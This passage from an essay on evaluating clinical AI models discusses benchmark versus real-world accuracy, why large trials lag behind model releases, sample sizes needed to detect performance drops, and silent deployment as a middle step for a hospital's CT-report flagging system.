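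The last part also depends partly on the models. Bean and colleagues report that the models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were correct. Participants with no medical training had to guess which to believe, and a benchmark could have penalised the models for the wrong suggestions. Raman and colleagues describe the 34% as deployment performance, but the participants were reading scenarios and were not ill themselves.

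The usual objection to requiring trials is that they can't keep pace with the models. Bean and colleagues, for example, collected their data between August and October 2024 and published in February 2026, by which time newer models had replaced all three they tested. DiMe, the Digital Medicine Society, likewise reports that many systems in the literature no longer reflect what is in use. If a hospital waits for a published trial of its exact model, the model may no longer be for sale when the trial appears.

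A test needs about 100 cases in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting even a fall as large as the one from 95% to 83%. Raman and colleagues are therefore too hopeful when they answer the related objection about cost by saying that checking task assumptions takes only a few samples from the place of use.

But the argument about speed applies most strongly to large randomised trials, which are only one kind of prospective study. McKinney and colleagues describe a middle stage, silent deployment, in which the model runs on live records but nobody acts on its output. At 100 CT reports a day, the hospital would have its 3,920 reports in under six weeks, though it would still have to label them. The hospital can use a silent run to find failed uploads, missing addenda and changed templates, but not to learn what the nurse will do with the flags.

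The nurse's role changes more slowly than the model does. A hospital could therefore run one trial of the model and nurse together, with some wards using the flags and others not, and repeat only the local test for each new version of the model. If the new version flags nearly the same reports as the old one, the trial's result probably still applies. If it flags many other reports, or presents them to the nurse differently, the hospital can no longer rely on the trial.
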